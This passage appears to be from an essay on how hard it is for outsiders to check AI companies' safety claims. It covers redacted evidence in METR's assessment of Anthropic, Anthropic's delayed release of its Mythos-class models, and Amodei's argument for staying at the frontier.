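Outsiders have trouble checking this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that evaluators such as METR still depend on company policy for their access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish,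 one of Anthropic's founders, said the material was commercially sensitive and could have increased the risk by showing other developers how to go faster. The second reason may well be sound, but readers cannot tell which redactions protected the public and which protected the company. The Dutch parliament had the same problem when it received Sandra Palmen's memo with the most important passages missing.

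AI companies do sometimes delay their work for the sake of safety. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a long reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's record. Amodei says that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held them back from general release until June, when it had better protection against their use in cyberattacks. He also welcomes harsh scrutiny of companies as large as Anthropic.

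Amodei argues more broadly that a careful company can raise standards across the industry, and that it has much more influence if its own models are among the best. He may be right, but this still gives Anthropic a reason not to fall behind. Having one of the most capable AI systems is therefore an instrumental goal for the company, whether it mainly wants profit or safety.
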